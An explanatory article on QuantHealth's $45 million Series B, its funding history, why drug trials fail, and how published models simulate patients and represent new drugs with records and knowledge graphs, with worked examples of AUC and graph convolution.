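# QuantHealth's $45 million financing and the simulation of clinical trials with AI

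## The August 2026 financing, the company and why trials fail

Clinical trial simulation uses models of the patients and the treatment to compute the likely result of a drug trial before anyone runs it. QuantHealth, based in Tel Aviv, sells simulation software to sponsors, the companies and institutions that design and pay for trials. The company announced on 4 August 2026 that it had completed a $45 million Series B, usually a start-up's second large round of venture funding, according to Globes' *Israeli clinical trial simulation co QuantiHealth [sic] raises $45m* (2026).

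Qumra Capital, a growth fund, led the round. Fierce Healthcare's *QuantHealth raises $45M series B to accelerate AI-driven clinical trial simulations* lists eight other investors: Pitango HealthTech, Sanofi Ventures, Artofin Venture Capital Fund, Bertelsmann Healthcare Investments, GC Ventures, NewHealth Ventures, Shoni Top Ventures and Esplanade Ventures. Pitango, Sanofi, Shoni Top and the Bertelsmann group had all invested before. Sanofi Ventures is the investment arm of a large drug maker that also works with QuantHealth, and one of its partners, Cris De Luca, took an observer's seat on the board. A drug maker can examine the product more closely than a purely financial fund can, so Sanofi's decision to invest again is some evidence in the company's favour, although its stake also gives it a reason to promote QuantHealth.

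HLTH's *QuantHealth Secures $45 Million Series B Led by Qumra Capital* (2026) lists these uses for the money: new AI models, larger datasets, more scientific validation, coverage of more than 40 indications (diseases or conditions that a drug treats) and products for planning how to position and sell a drug. Pennic (2026), in *Beyond Real-World Trial Iteration*, adds bigger client and sales teams. Nobody has published how the $45 million will be divided among these uses. An outsider would most want to see validation funded, because independent peer-reviewed validation remained limited, as Buntz (2026) noted in *The startup QuantHealth claims it can predict how any patient will respond*, and the "up to 90%" accuracy that appears in most coverage of the round is the company's own figure.

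The expansion starts from about 30 indications, although some accounts say 30 "therapeutic areas". A therapeutic area is much broader than an indication, since oncology is a single area and contains dozens of indications. QuantHealth's March 2026 release used both "nearly 30 therapeutic areas" and "30 diseases", but diseases is the more plausible reading.

The press reports of the round don't give a valuation, so they don't show what share of the company the investors bought. $45 million would buy 30% of a company worth $150 million after the round, or 10% of one worth $450 million.

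### Earlier rounds and the two published totals

QuantHealth operated without publicity until October 2022, when it announced a $2.6 million seed round (QuantHealth, 2022). It announced a $15 million Series A in August 2023. In January 2024 it said that Accenture Ventures, an unnamed contract research organisation (a firm that runs trials for sponsors) and others had extended that round to $17 million. Sanofi Ventures invested in October 2025. QuantHealth did not disclose the amount, but said it had now raised $30 million in total.

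| Announced | Round | Amount | Lead or named investor | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Seed | $2.6 million | Shoni Top | Not given |
| August 2023 | Series A | $15 million | Bertelsmann Investments and Pitango HealthTech | $20 million |
| January 2024 | Series A extension | $2 million | Accenture Ventures | Not given |
| October 2025 | Strategic investment | Undisclosed | Sanofi Ventures | $30 million |
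| August 2026 | Series B | $45 million | Qumra Capital | About $70 million, or $75 million |

Sources differ on how much QuantHealth has raised to date. Orr Inbar, the chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the total was approximately $70 million. *QuantHealth raises $45 million Series B* (2026), published by CTech, the English-language technology site of the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, gives $75 million. The higher figure is the sum of the $30 million the company had reported raising as of October 2025 and the new $45 million. The lower figure would mean the company had raised only about $25 million before the Series B, less than it had reported.

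The $75 million total looks better supported than the $70 million one because it agrees with the company's own earlier release, but no one has publicly explained the difference, and adding up the rounds doesn't resolve it. The seed, the extended Series A and the Series B come to $64.6 million. That leaves about $5.4 million of the lower total, or $10.4 million of the higher, for Sanofi's investment and any money the company never announced. Some money does seem to have gone unannounced, because in August 2023 the company gave its total as $20 million when the seed and Series A together came to $17.6 million.

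### The company and what it sells

Inbar and Arnon Horev founded QuantHealth in 2020. Inbar had worked at ConcertAI, a health data company. Horev, now chief strategy and operations officer, had led business operations at the life sciences company Nucleai and managed marketing and sales at EarlySense, which makes medical technology. CTech puts the staff at about 85, in New York and Tel Aviv. The entry *quant health ltd* in a directory kept by the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds research and development, has the same headcount and lists the company's stage as "Initial Revenues". That early stage is compatible with the company's report of eightfold sales growth, because such growth is easier to achieve from a small base.

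The most concrete public description of what a QuantHealth customer receives concerns Katina, a product the company launched in November 2023. A trial follows a protocol, a written plan that fixes who may enrol, what they receive, what the investigators measure and when. Katina generates a very large number of candidate protocols for a drug by varying the patient group, the treatment and the outcome used to judge the trial. It simulates and scores each one. The user can search the results, open a single protocol for more detail, and compare it with the standard of care, the treatment that patients would ordinarily get.

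The scores cover more than the chance of a positive result. A drug company's medical, commercial, operational and regulatory staff all have a say in a protocol, and they want different things from it. A protocol with strict entry rules may have the best chance of showing an effect, but it is useless if the company can't find enough patients who meet them. Inbar pitched Katina as a way for each group to look at the same simulated protocols and weigh what matters to it, such as ease of recruitment, the likelihood of approval or performance against competing drugs.

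QuantHealth builds simulated patients from real-world data, meaning health records and insurance claims from ordinary care with identifying details removed. Each simulated patient is a model of an individual person, and the software predicts that patient's outcomes under a treatment.

Inbar told Buntz that customers also use the same predictions to decide which drugs to advance, drop, combine or license from other companies. One published case study concerns a choice among three possible drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. Inbar said that investors had also asked for help in judging biotechnology companies before a major trial result. In May 2026 QuantHealth added a product that forecasts how competitors' drugs will perform, without using any data from the competitors. A drug can beat a placebo in its own trial and still sell badly because a rival drug has shown a larger benefit. According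 to the company's figures, more than a third of launched medicines fall short of commercial expectations.

Drug discovery companies such as Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, use AI to find or design molecules. QuantHealth starts with an existing drug, often one in its earliest human trials or just short of them, and simulates how patients would respond to it. Most of the money has gone to discovery. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a McKinsey estimate that investment in AI drug discovery reached $8.4 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure, with molecule design getting most of the attention. Inbar argues that this helps his company because every additional molecule needs a trial, but he conceded to Buntz that the expected flood of AI-designed drugs "hasn't quite hit", so that part of his case is still a forecast.

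Patient-recruitment companies look for people who fit a protocol the sponsor has already settled, whereas QuantHealth tries to influence the protocol itself. QuantHealth is harder to distinguish from Noetik, a company that uses biological data to match cancer patients to treatments. In *QuantHealth Snags $45M to Simulate Clinical Trials Before Patients Ever Enroll*, Inbar told MedCity News that Noetik works only in oncology and concentrates on sorting patients, while QuantHealth covers many diseases and predicts whether the whole trial will succeed. That distinction is fair but incomplete, because choosing the right patients is also one of the main things QuantHealth offers, so the two probably compete for some of the same work in oncology.

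### How a clinical trial works

New drugs normally pass through three phases of testing in people. Phase 1 trials are small and mainly check safety. Phase 2 trials are larger and give the first serious indication of whether the drug helps patients, and at what dose. Phase 3 trials are the large studies of efficacy and safety that regulators require before approval. The sequence takes years, and according to KSL, the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human testing.

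The main difficulty in these trials is that patients change for reasons unrelated to the drug. Some recover on their own, some get worse whatever they take, and some feel better because a doctor is paying attention to them. So a trial measuring a drug's effect usually has a control arm, a group of patients who receive a placebo or the standard treatment instead of the new drug. Randomisation means that chance decides who goes into which arm. If doctors chose, they might steer sicker patients towards the new drug, and the results would then partly reflect how sick people were at the start. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to record, so any later difference between them comes from the treatment or from luck.

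Before the trial starts, the sponsor also names a primary endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the trial succeeded, such as survival time, a symptom score or the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Naming it in advance matters because a trial measures dozens of outcomes, and a sponsor who chose afterwards could nearly always find one that came out well. By the usual convention, the trial succeeds if the new drug does better than the control on the primary endpoint and a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur less than 5% of the time if the drug were no different from the control.

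By this definition, a trial can fail even if the drug works. Suppose that 30% of patients improve on standard treatment and that a new drug truly raises this to 40%. With 100 patients in each arm, the trial has only about a 32% chance of success, because random variation can hide the drug's effect. Changing only the protocol, to 400 patients in each arm, raises the chance to about 84%.

Other choices in the protocol matter in similar ways. If the drug helps only patients at an early stage of the disease, a trial that enrols everyone will dilute the effect. If the benefit takes a year to appear, a six-month endpoint will miss it. It is also harder to show a benefit over a strong existing treatment than over a placebo. QuantHealth proposes to test these choices in software. The idea is initially plausible because a trial's outcome depends partly on choices that can be changed before the first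 patient enrols.

### Failed drugs and failed trials

Roughly 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. Nearly every account of the August round mentions a 90% failure rate. The MedCity News article correctly applies it to drugs in its first sentence, but the summary at the top wrongly calls it the industry's "trial failure rate". A drug has to get through several trials and a regulator's review, and a single failure can be enough to end its development.

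Nine in ten drugs could fail even if nearly half of all trials succeeded, because the risk of failure compounds across trials. If a drug had to pass three trials and had a 46% chance of passing each, its overall chance of success would be about 10%.

The real rates differ from phase to phase. The most widely quoted study is *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, which the American trade association BIO published in 2021 with Informa Pharma Intelligence and QLS Advisors. It found that 52.0% of development programmes moved on from Phase 1, 28.9% from Phase 2 and 57.8% from Phase 3, and that regulators approved 90.6% of those submitted to them. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 7.9%. Out of 1,000 drugs that start Phase 1, about 520 reach Phase 2, 150 reach Phase 3, 87 go to a regulator and 79 win approval.

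Phase 2 has the lowest success rate, which makes sense because it is usually where a drug first has to show that it works. QuantHealth likewise put the typical Phase 2 success rate below 30% in a July 2025 release.

Estimates of the overall rate vary. According to the Reuters story on KSL, about 12% of candidates win approval, a rate that has changed little in decades. Part of the gap probably comes from what each study counts. The BIO study counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme, so a drug that fails in three cancers and wins approval in a fourth counts as three failures and one success, whereas counting by drug would record a single success.

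Even the phase-by-phase rates measure how often a programme moves on, which is not quite how often trials succeed. A programme can continue after a failed trial if the sponsor tries again with different patients, and it can end after a successful one because a rival's drug looks better or the money runs out. Still, these rates describe single trials much more accurately than the 90% figure does. If 90% of trials failed, a forecaster who always predicted failure would be right nine times in ten, but going by the BIO figures, that forecaster would be wrong more often than right in Phase 3.

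MedCity News describes QuantHealth as seeking to shrink the 90% rate. To do that, simulation would have to help sponsors rescue drugs that would otherwise fail, or keep weak ones from entering human trials. If a simulation correctly predicts that a Phase 3 trial will fail and the sponsor cancels it, the sponsor saves the cost of the trial and spares patients a treatment that would not have helped them, but the drug still never reaches the market, so the rate stays the same.

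### Why drugs fail

Drugs usually fail because they don't work well enough or aren't safe enough. QuantHealth attributes 75% of failures to efficacy and safety, a figure that Globes and others repeated in August 2026. Richard Harrison found a similar share in an independent analysis published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2016. Using the reasons companies gave for Phase 2 and Phase 3 failures between 2013 and 2015, he attributed 52% to efficacy and 24% to safety. Most of the rest were strategic or commercial decisions to drop drugs that might well have worked.

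In its first release, QuantHealth went further and attributed the efficacy and safety failures to a lack of "drug-population and drug-protocol fit", meaning that sponsors had tested the drugs in the wrong patients or under the wrong plan. Much of the company's sales argument depends on this claim. Inbar made a similar one to Fierce Healthcare in August 2026, saying that most failures come from problems "that could have been caught earlier".

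Neither statement came with supporting data, and the 75% figure doesn't provide any. "Lack of efficacy" describes how a trial ended. It covers both drugs that would have worked in a better-chosen group of patients and drugs whose biological premise was wrong, which would have failed with any choice of patients or endpoint. The published breakdowns don't separate the two, so they don't show how many failures a better protocol would have prevented.

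Some of the potential savings from simulation do not depend on that number, however. A sponsor would gain from an accurate warning that a drug has no effect, even though the only useful response is to stop. The company's chief medical officer, Francisco Beca, leaned towards this more modest argument when he told Reuters, in the story on KSL, that the industry should ask how to "run fewer trials that are going to fail".

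A wrong warning from a simulation could end the development of a drug that works. In September 2026 a late-stage trial of Novartis' del-desiran, a drug for a rare muscular dystrophy, missed its goal, and the company's shares fell 11%. The chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year. A correct forecast of the failure would have been worth a great deal to Novartis, but a sponsor expecting that much revenue would need strong reasons to trust a simulation before giving up the trial.

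## Building simulated patients and describing a new drug to the model

Simulating a trial requires representing both the patients and the drug as numbers. QuantHealth has described its method only in outline, but several university and drug-company groups have published similar models in enough detail to follow step by step.

### From medical records to a dated sequence

QuantHealth uses the two main forms of real-world data, insurance claims and electronic health records. An insurance claim is a request for payment, so it lists the date, the diagnosis, the procedures, any drugs dispensed and the price, mostly as standard codes. Clinics and hospitals keep electronic health records for their own use, and these can also contain test results and doctors' notes.

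In *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ReClaim on medical claims alone. The claims came from MarketScan, a commercial database covering more than 200 million insured Americans. They illustrate the method with an invented patient, a man born in 1974 whose insurance began in January 2018.

| Month | Entries in the man's record |
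|---|---|
| November 2020 | Clinic visit: chest pain, type 2 diabetes, heart tracing, blood tests. Pharmacy: metformin |
| June 2021 | Clinic visit: high blood pressure, blood tests. Pharmacy: two blood pressure drugs |
| July 2021 | Clinic visit: diabetes, abnormal blood fats, blood tests. Pharmacy: semaglutide, vitamin D |
| April 2022 | Hospital admission: nausea and vomiting, abdominal pain, past weight-loss surgery |
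| April 2023 | Clinic visit: diabetes, blood tests |
| December 2023 | Insurance ends |

The researchers convert this history into a string of tokens, units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The diagnosis code for the man's diabetes, E11.9, becomes two tokens, "E11" for type 2 diabetes and "9" for the subtype, so the model can recognise that E11.9 and E11.2 are forms of the same disease. Pharmacy codes identify the exact product, which is more detail than the model can use, so the researchers keep only the active ingredient. Other tokens record what each visit cost and how many months passed before the next one. These simplifications cut the vocabulary to about 20,900 tokens, from the more than 180,000 needed to include every original code. The average person's history has 517 tokens and covers 45 months.

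Claims carry exact dates, but Ma and colleagues group events by month because late and irregular reporting makes the daily order unreliable. When they compared daily, weekly and monthly versions, the monthly one predicted best. QuantHealth advertises its own model's "much greater temporal resolution" as an advance. Finer timing may help with hospital data that has reliable timestamps, but the ReClaim comparison suggests that it doesn't always improve predictions.

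### How the model turns a history into a forecast

ReClaim is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Then, layer by layer, it updates each vector with information from earlier tokens, using a mechanism called attention to compute how much weight each one gets. When updating the vector for the man's June 2021 blood pressure diagnosis, for example, the model can give a lot of weight to his diabetes diagnosis seven months earlier and very little to the price of the visit. Finally, it uses the last token's vector to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

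During training, the model predicts the next token in real histories and is penalised for poor predictions. Suppose that, given the man's record up to his first pharmacy visit, it assigns metformin a probability of 20%. He did receive metformin, so the penalty is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. At 50%, it would be 0.69. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that a similar history will give metformin a higher probability next time. Over about 62 billion tokens, the model learns which diagnoses, drugs and procedures tend to follow which, without anyone specifying that metformin treats diabetes.

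Suppose we want to know how likely the man is to enter hospital within a year of the end of July 2021, just after his first semaglutide. The model starts with his record up to that date, draws a next token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the history, and repeats this until the new tokens cover a year. Running the whole process many times produces many possible futures. If 90 out of 1,000 include a hospital admission, the forecast is 9%. Ma and colleagues used 20 futures per person to forecast medical costs. That number would give only a coarse estimate of a probability, because each future would count for five percentage points.

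Some methods are quicker. Ma and colleagues gave ReClaim a second round of training on 100,000 histories to predict new diseases, and it could then score every disease at once without generating possible futures. The model in *DT-Transformer* (Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues, 2026) predicts the next event and estimates a yearly rate for each disease. If the rate stays constant, the probability of the disease appearing within *t* years is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*). A rate of 0.05 a year gives a probability of 4.9% within one year and 13.9% within three.

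All of this forecasts what will happen to a patient under the care already in the record, but a simulated trial also has to change the treatment. QuantHealth's *Predict How Any Patient Will Respond to Any Therapy*, a description of its technology, describes taking a patient's history apart and putting it back together with a different treatment at a chosen point. For the invented man, this would mean replacing semaglutide with another drug in July 2021 and running the forecast again. Companies usually call this edited history a "digital twin". The difference between the two forecasts is not necessarily the effect of the drug, because doctors give different drugs to different kinds of patients.

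### How well published models predict

In the invented record, the man entered hospital nine months after starting semaglutide. This single outcome doesn't show whether a 9% forecast was good or bad, because it is compatible with almost any probability. Researchers therefore grade these models over many patients, usually by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who later developed a disease than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. For example, two patients who fell ill might have scores of 0.30 and 0.10, and three who stayed well might have scores of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The patient who fell ill has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%.

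AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so halving every score would leave the AUC at 83%. This is a limitation for trial simulation, because a trial's result depends on how many patients improve in each arm, and a model could rank patients well while getting that number badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues also checked the size of their predictions and found that predicted yearly rates of disease roughly tracked the observed ones.

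ReClaim reached a mean AUC of 75.6% across 1,208 diseases when it predicted at least a year ahead for people whose records it had not trained on. Delphi, an earlier transformer for disease histories, scored 69.4% on the same task, and LightGBM, a standard method that builds a separate set of decision trees for each disease, scored 66.3%. ReClaim's score fell from 81.0% for predictions one month ahead to 61.1% for predictions five years ahead, so simulations of trials with long follow-up may be less reliable.

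The results were also worse for the period after the training data ended. Ma and colleagues trained ReClaim on records up to the end of 2022 and tested it on diseases that patients developed from 2023 onward. Its mean AUC was 67.9%, while LightGBM's fell to 50.4%, barely better than guessing. Trial simulations concern the future, so these scores are more relevant than those from the training period.

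DT-Transformer is much smaller. Zhu and colleagues trained it on diagnoses from 1.7 million patients of Mass General Brigham, a health system with 11 hospitals. Its median AUC across 896 diseases was 87.1%, against 65.7% for a baseline that used only age and sex. This can't be compared with ReClaim's lower figure, because DT-Transformer was predicting the next event in the record, typically 42 days away. When it was given records only through 2022 and tested on diseases first recorded in 2024, its median AUC was 71.3%.

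Two of the 2024 results are particularly relevant to drug trials. For cancers, DT-Transformer had an average AUC of 65.7%, compared with 64.1% for age and sex alone. For death, the model scored 69.3% and the age-and-sex baseline 71.6%, so the model ranked patients slightly worse despite using their full diagnostic history. Predicting who will get cancer is a different task from predicting how a cancer patient will fare, and DT-Transformer had no data on drugs, scans or laboratory results. Still, survival is one of the most important trial endpoints, and diagnosis codes alone seem a weak basis for forecasting it.

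| Model | Patients in training | Main inputs | Parameters | AUC, patients not used in training | AUC, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuantHealth's LRDM v1.0, May 2025 | 100 million | Claims, health records, knowledge graph | 138 million | Not published | Not published |
| ReClaim, May 2026 | 118 million | Diagnoses, procedures, drugs, costs | 140 million to 1.7 billion | 75.6% (mean, a year or more ahead) | 67.9% (mean, from 2023) |
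| DT-Transformer, May 2026 | 1.7 million | Diagnoses, age, sex, smoking, alcohol | 2.2 million | 87.1% (median, next event) | 71.3% (median, 2024) |

### QuantHealth's foundation model

QuantHealth announced its Large Real-World Drug Model, or LRDM v1.0, in May 2025. The company calls it a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many prediction tasks. Eran Barash, who leads machine learning at QuantHealth, said it was trained on 100 million patients and 30 billion drug-patient pairs. He said it had 138 million parameters, about 100 times as many as the company's previous model.

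That makes LRDM almost the same size as the smallest ReClaim. Before the second round of training, going from 140 million parameters to 1.7 billion raised ReClaim's mean AUC only from 60.5% to 61.8%. The second round, with just 100,000 histories, added almost 14 points to the largest version. LRDM's size therefore doesn't count against QuantHealth. But QuantHealth has published very little about what it trained the model to predict, which would be more informative to an outsider than the model's size.

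The 30 billion pairs are harder to interpret because QuantHealth has not defined the term. They average 300 per patient, far more than the number of different drugs a person normally takes. ReClaim's data contain about 66 drug entries per person over an average of 45 months, so counting every repeat prescription over a longer history could explain much of the 300. QuantHealth might also be counting patients paired with drugs they never took, which some training methods use as contrasting examples.

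QuantHealth usually cites a larger database of 350 million patients, and Inbar told Buntz that "we basically have the entire U.S. population at our fingertips". The total is slightly more than the U.S. population. It may include people who have since died and count some people twice, since someone who changes insurer can have two records. Ma and colleagues warn that MarketScan's enrollees, too, may not correspond exactly to individual people. They also had to discard a large share of their records, such as those with less than 180 days of insurance or no drug coverage. A similar clean-up might explain why QuantHealth trained on 100 million patients when it had 350 million.

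The amount of data per patient is also uncertain. QuantHealth's description of its technology gives a figure of more than 10,000 data points per patient, but Drug Discovery and Development reported a total of 1 trillion. That is about 2,900 for each of 350 million people, and the total includes data on drugs. The higher figure may describe only the best-documented patients.

QuantHealth says that what LRDM learns from large populations carries over to rare diseases and small subgroups, a process called transfer learning. ReClaim's results give this claim some indirect support. Its average AUC was slightly higher for rare diseases than for common ones, and its lead over LightGBM, which had to learn each disease separately, was largest for the rare ones. But ReClaim was predicting who develops a rare disease. A sponsor would be paying for predictions of how people with a rare disease will respond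 to a drug, which these results don't test.

### What the records leave out

Doctors tested the invented man's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, at all four of his clinic visits. Change in HbA1c is the usual primary endpoint in trials of diabetes drugs. But his claims contain no HbA1c values, because an insurer pays for the test whatever the result. The claims show that he took semaglutide and had the test again, but a model trained on such records has no data on whether the drug worked.

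Other diseases have the same problem. Many cancer trials judge a drug by the size of tumours on scans, which radiologists measure on a fixed schedule. Trials in depression or inflammatory bowel disease often use symptom scores from questionnaires. Claims contain neither measurement. Hospital records hold some of it in scan reports and doctors' notes, but in routine care doctors rarely measure tumours on a trial's schedule or give every patient the same questionnaire.

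When patient records lack the outcome of interest, a model builder can use a proxy endpoint, which is a recorded event that usually accompanies that outcome. For instance, a switch to a new cancer drug often means that the tumour has grown. But patients also switch because of side effects, so treating every switch as tumour growth can produce a false result.

Suppose that tumours grow within a year in 40% of patients on each of two drugs, A and B, and that 80% of those patients switch treatment. Among the patients whose tumours don't grow, 10% switch from drug A because of side effects, and 30% switch from drug B. Overall, 38% of patients leave drug A and 50% leave drug B. A model that treats switching as tumour growth would make drug A look clearly better at controlling the cancer, although the two are equally good at it. More data wouldn't correct this error, because even with 100 million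 patients the model would only estimate the rate of switching more precisely.

Diagnosis codes are proxies too. When Ma and colleagues tested ReClaim on prediabetes, they counted a person with a code for diabetes but none for prediabetes as not having the condition. They say that in such cases the AUC measures how well the model predicts what appears in claims, which may differ from who becomes ill. Doctors and hospitals also choose codes partly with payment in mind.

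Hospital records fill some of the gaps, and QuantHealth says its data include free text as well as codes. But hospital records can miss care given elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues couldn't see any care that patients received outside the Mass General Brigham network, so a patient treated elsewhere looked the same as one who stayed well. Claims, by contrast, follow a person from one hospital to another as long as the insurance lasts.

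For cancer, researchers at the drug maker Roche and its subsidiary Genentech have tried using fewer patients and richer records. In *TwinWeaver*, Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues (2026) used the records of 93,054 patients with 20 types of cancer, including laboratory values and genetic tests of their tumours. They wrote each patient's history as ordinary text and used these texts to train an existing language model, Llama 3.1, to forecast blood measurements and events such as death, cancer progression and a change of therapy. They called the resulting model Genie Digital Twin.

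They then tested it on patients from two lung cancer trials, using only measurements from the start of treatment. After further training on two similar trials, it correctly predicted which of two patients would see their cancer progress or die sooner 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the best competing method. (This measure is the concordance index, a version of AUC for the time until an event.) On ordinary patient records, it scored 50.2% at predicting the spread of cancer, no better than chance and worse than a simpler method, probably because only three of the cancer types had enough data on spread. Richer records seem to help, but a gain of 2.4 points over the best competing method is modest.

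Both of those trials tested atezolizumab, an immunotherapy already on the market, so the ordinary records probably included people who had taken it. In his interview with Buntz, Inbar called predicting the response to a marketed immunotherapy "the easy version". QuantHealth focuses on new drugs, for which no such records exist.

### Describing a drug by its connections

A model with a fixed vocabulary has no token for a new drug. When Makarov and colleagues tested an older model of this kind, its vocabulary covered only 11 of the 283 therapies in their data. Adding a token for each missing drug works if patients have taken it, because the model can learn from what happened to them. If nobody has taken the drug, the model has no outcomes from which to learn what the token means. A model that reads text can accept the drug's name, but the name of a new compound gives almost no information about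 what it does.

The usual solution is a knowledge graph, a database of entities joined by labelled relations. For a new arthritis drug, it might record that the compound *inhibits* the protein JAK1, that JAK1 *takes part in* immune signalling, and that immune signalling *is involved in* rheumatoid arthritis. The protein a drug acts on is its target, and a chain of interacting proteins is a pathway. QuantHealth says its graph draws on more than 30 sources, holds over 5 million data points, and links drugs to diseases through targets, pathways, cells and anatomy. For a new drug, the company derives a "unique signature" from hundreds or thousands of these connections, based on the drug's target, structure and clinical context.

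QuantHealth hasn't published its formula, but a signature of this kind is normally a vector that a graph neural network computes from the drug's neighbours. A standard rule, the relational graph convolution, is:

$$h_v' = \sigma\left(W_0 h_v + \sum_{r} \frac{1}{|N_r(v)|} \sum_{u \in N_r(v)} W_r h_u\right)$$

Here *v* is the drug, *h* with subscript *v* is its starting vector, and *h* with a prime is its new one. For each type of relation *r*, such as "inhibits" or "resembles", the rule averages the vectors of the neighbours *u* that have that relation to the drug. The *W* terms are tables of numbers, learned in training, that determine how much, and in what way, each relation affects the new vector. σ is often a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

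In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, the first reflecting immune signalling and the second the growth of blood vessels. Real vectors have many more numbers and no such labels. A new compound starts at (0, 0). It inhibits two immune proteins, JAK1 at (0.8, 0.2) and TYK2 at (0.6, 0.4), whose vectors average (0.7, 0.3). It also resembles an existing drug at (0.5, 0.1). If "inhibits" counts fully and "resembles" counts half, the compound's new vector is (0.7, 0.3) + (0.25, 0.05) = (0.95, 0.35).

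The model can now compare the compound with diseases, for instance by multiplying the matching numbers in their vectors and adding the results. Rheumatoid arthritis, at (0.9, 0.1), scores 0.89. Wet macular degeneration, an eye disease in which abnormal blood vessels grow, is at (0.1, 0.9) and scores 0.41. The scores are not probabilities. Training adjusts the *W* tables and the starting vectors until drugs score highly with the diseases they are known to treat. Running the rule a second time adds information from the neighbours' neighbours, so the compound's vector also reflects the pathways that JAK1 belongs to.

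The compound's vector was built without patient records. A chemist can supply the target and the structure before anyone takes a dose, so a model can make a prediction about an untested drug. The prediction's quality depends on what the graph contains. If the graph recorded only that a drug "targets" JAK1, for example, a drug that blocks the protein would look the same as one that activates it.

### What graph-based systems have shown

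*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, by Huang, Chandak and colleagues, describes TxGNN, a system that uses this approach to look for new uses for existing drugs. It covers 17,080 diseases, many of which have no treatment. When there is little information about a disease, TxGNN finds diseases with similar connections and draws on their vectors. In tests on diseases whose treatments had been hidden from the model, it identified suitable drugs 49.2% more accurately than earlier methods. This is good evidence that graphs can help make up for missing information, but TxGNN matches poorly understood diseases with well-known drugs, while QuantHealth has to deal with poorly understood drugs, often for well-known diseases.

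PlaNet comes closer to trial simulation. In *Predicting drug outcome of population via clinical knowledge graph*, Brbić, Yasunaga and colleagues (2024) added clinical trials to the graph. According to slides from Stanford, where part of the team worked, the graph has nodes for each trial arm, its drug, disease, population and primary outcome, and any adverse events. Each trial arm therefore gets a vector that combines information about the drug's chemistry and the people who took it. Brbić and colleagues report that PlaNet can predict efficacy and adverse events for experimental drugs absent from its training data, and can estimate how a different patient population would change the result. PlaNet makes these predictions for groups of patients, whereas QuantHealth says it predicts outcomes for each person.

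Newer systems apply transformers to the graph itself. *Network Medicine GPT* (Baumbach, 2026) presents NetMedGPT, which learns by filling in hidden entries in a biomedical graph, much as ReClaim learns by predicting the next event. One such model can handle several tasks without separate training for each. This approach could help with a weakness of simpler graph methods, which give a protein the same vector in every tissue, even though it may behave differently from one to another.

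A developer still has to connect the drug's vector to the patient's history. Zitnik Lab's *Embeddings of Clinical Codes Enable Knowledge-Grounded AI in Medicine* describes a way to do part of this. The researchers joined eight coding systems used in health records into one graph and computed vectors for 153,166 codes covering diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and procedures. A patient model could use such vectors in place of the ones it normally learns for each token. The developer could then insert a new drug into the invented man's history in July 2021 by giving the model a vector computed from the graph. QuantHealth says that LRDM draws on both knowledge graphs and patient databases, so LRDM may do something similar, but the company hasn't explained how it joins them.

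### What carries over to a first-in-class drug

For this to work, the model must have learned a general relationship between a drug's vector and what happens to patients. It can learn that only from the relatively few drugs that patients have taken. ReClaim was trained on data from 118 million people, but its vocabulary contains just 2,473 drug ingredients. QuantHealth's database reportedly holds more than 700,000 drug entities, but most are probably experimental compounds or different versions of the same drug, with few or no patient records. Another billion prescriptions for metformin would teach a model more about people who take metformin, but very little about a drug that works in a new way. The figure of 30 billion drug-patient pairs therefore greatly overstates the evidence available for learning the general relationship.

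The model should predict a new drug's effects best when similar drugs already exist. If the drug blocks JAK1, the model can use the records of people who took earlier JAK inhibitors, including the problems they had. A first-in-class drug is the first to work through its mechanism, so there are no such records for it. The graph can still connect it to diseases through its target's pathway, and perhaps to drugs that act elsewhere on that pathway. But the model has no data on what happens in patients when a drug acts on the target itself.

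Even then, a model can predict how patients in the control arm will do on a placebo or standard treatment as well as it can for any other trial, because that forecast doesn't involve the new drug. Genetics can also stand in for missing drug data. Some people are born with variants that weaken the gene for PCSK9, a protein that raises cholesterol, and they have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. Before any PCSK9 drug reached the market, this strongly suggested that blocking the protein would help. A graph that links genes to diseases can include such evidence.

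Dose is much harder to represent. A link reading "compound inhibits JAK1" is the same whether the patient takes one milligram or a hundred. ReClaim loses the dose when it reduces each product to its active ingredient, so semaglutide injections for diabetes, higher-dose injections for obesity and daily tablets all become one token. QuantHealth's other founder, Horev, told NoCamels in 2024 that its platform accounts for dosage, frequency and how patients receive the drug. The platform could learn the effects of these settings from records for a marketed drug, but for an untested compound somebody has to estimate how the effect varies with dose from laboratory work, animal studies or early human trials, and the simulation can be no more accurate than that estimate.

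A drug can also act on proteins other than its intended target, and the graph contains only known interactions. Torcetrapib, the first drug of its class to reach a large Phase 3 trial, raised "good" cholesterol by blocking a protein called CETP. Pfizer stopped development in 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug than in the comparison group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and levels of the hormone aldosterone. Later CETP inhibitors largely lacked those effects, so the effects seem to have come from the molecule itself and not from blocking CETP. A model given only the intended target would have had no basis for predicting them.

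Safety data for existing drugs can supply part of a new drug's description. *Exploring Drug Safety Through Knowledge Graphs* (2026) covers protein kinase inhibitors, which block enzymes from a large family of similar ones and often hit several at once. Its graph combines results from randomised trials with a measure called the proportional reporting ratio. If 3% of the side-effect reports for one drug mention a heart rhythm problem, and 1% of the reports for other drugs do, the ratio is 3. A new kinase inhibitor has no ratio of its own until people have taken it and reported side effects, but the ratios of related drugs are useful warnings.

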